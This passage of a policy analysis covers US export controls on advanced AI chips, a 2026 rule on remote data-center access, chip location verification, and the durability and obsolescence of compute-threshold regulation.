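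BIS finally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, as part of a narrower rule on rented chips. It kept an exception for chip manufacturers and the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

### Rented chips and location checks

BIS had said in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, so a Chinese company that could not legally buy advanced chips could use them in a data center in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes how the new rule narrows that position.

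An exporter now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, or roughly 760 to 1,000 H100s. That much hardware would take more than four years at full speed to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule applies to far smaller users than the 2023 reporting duty did.

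Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how BIS tried to close loopholes. Operators must add up the computing power of data centers they run as one system, so they cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between buildings. The rule also covers chips that an operator bought for another purpose and later turned over to Chinese customers. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule separately requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though companies with American headquarters are mostly exempt.

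Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which is an unusual thing for an agency to say about its own regulation. Wiley called the rule "long-awaited," so the scandal probably sped up work that was already under way.

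Much of the rule depends on what an exporter knows about where its chips end up. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would address this by requiring, within 180 days of enactment, that exported advanced chips have some means of verifying their location.

One way to do this is to time a chip's replies to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the chip's reply to make it look farther away, but cannot make it look closer. The check would reveal that a chip had moved from Malaysia to China, but not that a Chinese company was renting a chip that had stayed in Malaysia. The bill and the new rule therefore address different ways of getting around the same controls.

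Cotton's bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Any chip measure is most likely to pass as part of the annual defense bill, because Congress passes one every year. On December 3, 2026, lawmakers were still considering adding stricter chip controls to it and seeking Trump's approval, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

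### Are quick rules easier to drop?

Export controls can skip the comment period that slows most American rules. The U.S. Code exempts them, with narrow exceptions, from the usual rulemaking procedures and from the usual court review of agency decisions. The president only has to notify two congressional committees in advance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could therefore put both the Diffusion Rule and the November 2026 rule into effect before asking for comments. By mid-May, BIS had received 67 comments on the Diffusion Rule but had already decided not to enforce it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

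The same exemption makes a rule easy to stop. Insurers went to court and saved the airbag rule, but a company that wanted to keep the Diffusion Rule could not have asked a court to make BIS justify its repeal. Companies that prepared early for May 2025 lost the money they had spent and had little recourse, which gives data center operators a reason to delay preparing for February 2027.

Skipping the comment period did not cause the Diffusion Rule to fail. The reporting rule and the cloud rule both went through the ordinary comment process, and neither was finished when the Trump administration took office. If BIS had also proposed the Diffusion Rule for comment, the administration would have inherited an unfinished draft, which is even easier to abandon than a rule already issued.

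BIS also issued its October 2022 controls on chips for China without a comment period first, and it has mostly expanded them since, "albeit in fits and starts," as Morrison Foerster put it. When the presidency changed hands, these controls had been in force for more than two years and both parties wanted to limit China's access to advanced chips, whereas the Diffusion Rule was a week old and restricted sales to friendly countries. The China controls have remained in place under the new president.

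Compute thresholds have also survived where a legislature wrote them into law. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on time in August 2025, and California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. So the comment period mostly affects how fast a rule can be adopted or withdrawn, while its survival seems to depend more on support from a legislature or from both parties. This inference rests on a handful of rules, and the China controls have an advantage few safety rules share because many of the people they hurt are foreign competitors with no vote.

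### Could compute thresholds go out of date?

A rule that depends on a technical measure can fail when the technology changes, as NHTSA's draft did once the FCC replaced DSRC. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law & AI, gives an older example. In 1992 Congress required the makers of digital music recorders to pay royalties, assuming that digital tape would become standard in American homes. The law did not cover recordings on computer hard drives, so a court ruled that an early MP3 player that copied music only from hard drives was exempt. The court acknowledged that its ruling would "effectively eviscerate" the law. The Institute lists compute thresholds among the measures that could fail in a similar way.

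One threat to these rules is more efficient training. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, far below the usual threshold.

The other threat comes from computation after training. A model can often get better answers by working through a problem at length, or by trying many solutions and keeping the best. A training threshold does not count this computation. BIS's 2024 proposal covered some computation after the main training run, because its definition of training included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model. It did not cover the computation a finished model uses to answer questions. The November 2026 rule is less exposed to this problem because it counts the computing power a customer can use, whether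 for training or for running a model.

Defenders of compute thresholds accept that the thresholds are crude. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) argues that their main advantage is making potentially dangerous systems easy to identify in advance, and recommends ways to close the loopholes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats them as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer inspection. On this view, a threshold will catch some safe models and miss some dangerous ones, but it is far easier to enforce than a general requirement that models be safe.

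This is a good defense of a reporting duty, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to file some paperwork. It is a weaker defense of a law that bans or licenses models, and it does not address dangerous models below the threshold.

Alternatives to rules based on computing power also have problems. A developer can calculate the computation for a training run before it starts, but nobody can test what a model can do until it exists. Trump's 2026 order relies on classified capability tests and does not define "covered frontier model", so a developer could not tell from the order whether a planned model would qualify.

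A threshold is also easier to correct than a radio standard, because the government only has to change a number. Deciding whether to raise or lower it is harder. The largest training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold covers more companies every year, which is a reason to raise it. BIS expected in 2024 that updates might limit the growth in the number of companies covered. However, more efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold.

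Biden's order let the Commerce Department update its thresholds regularly, but the next president could revoke the whole order in a day. A threshold set by statute is harder for a new president to remove, but also harder to update. To get both advantages, the EU's AI Act sets the 10²⁵ threshold in law and lets the Commission change it through a delegated act. Parliament or the Council could still block a change, as governments did with the car radio standard in 2019.
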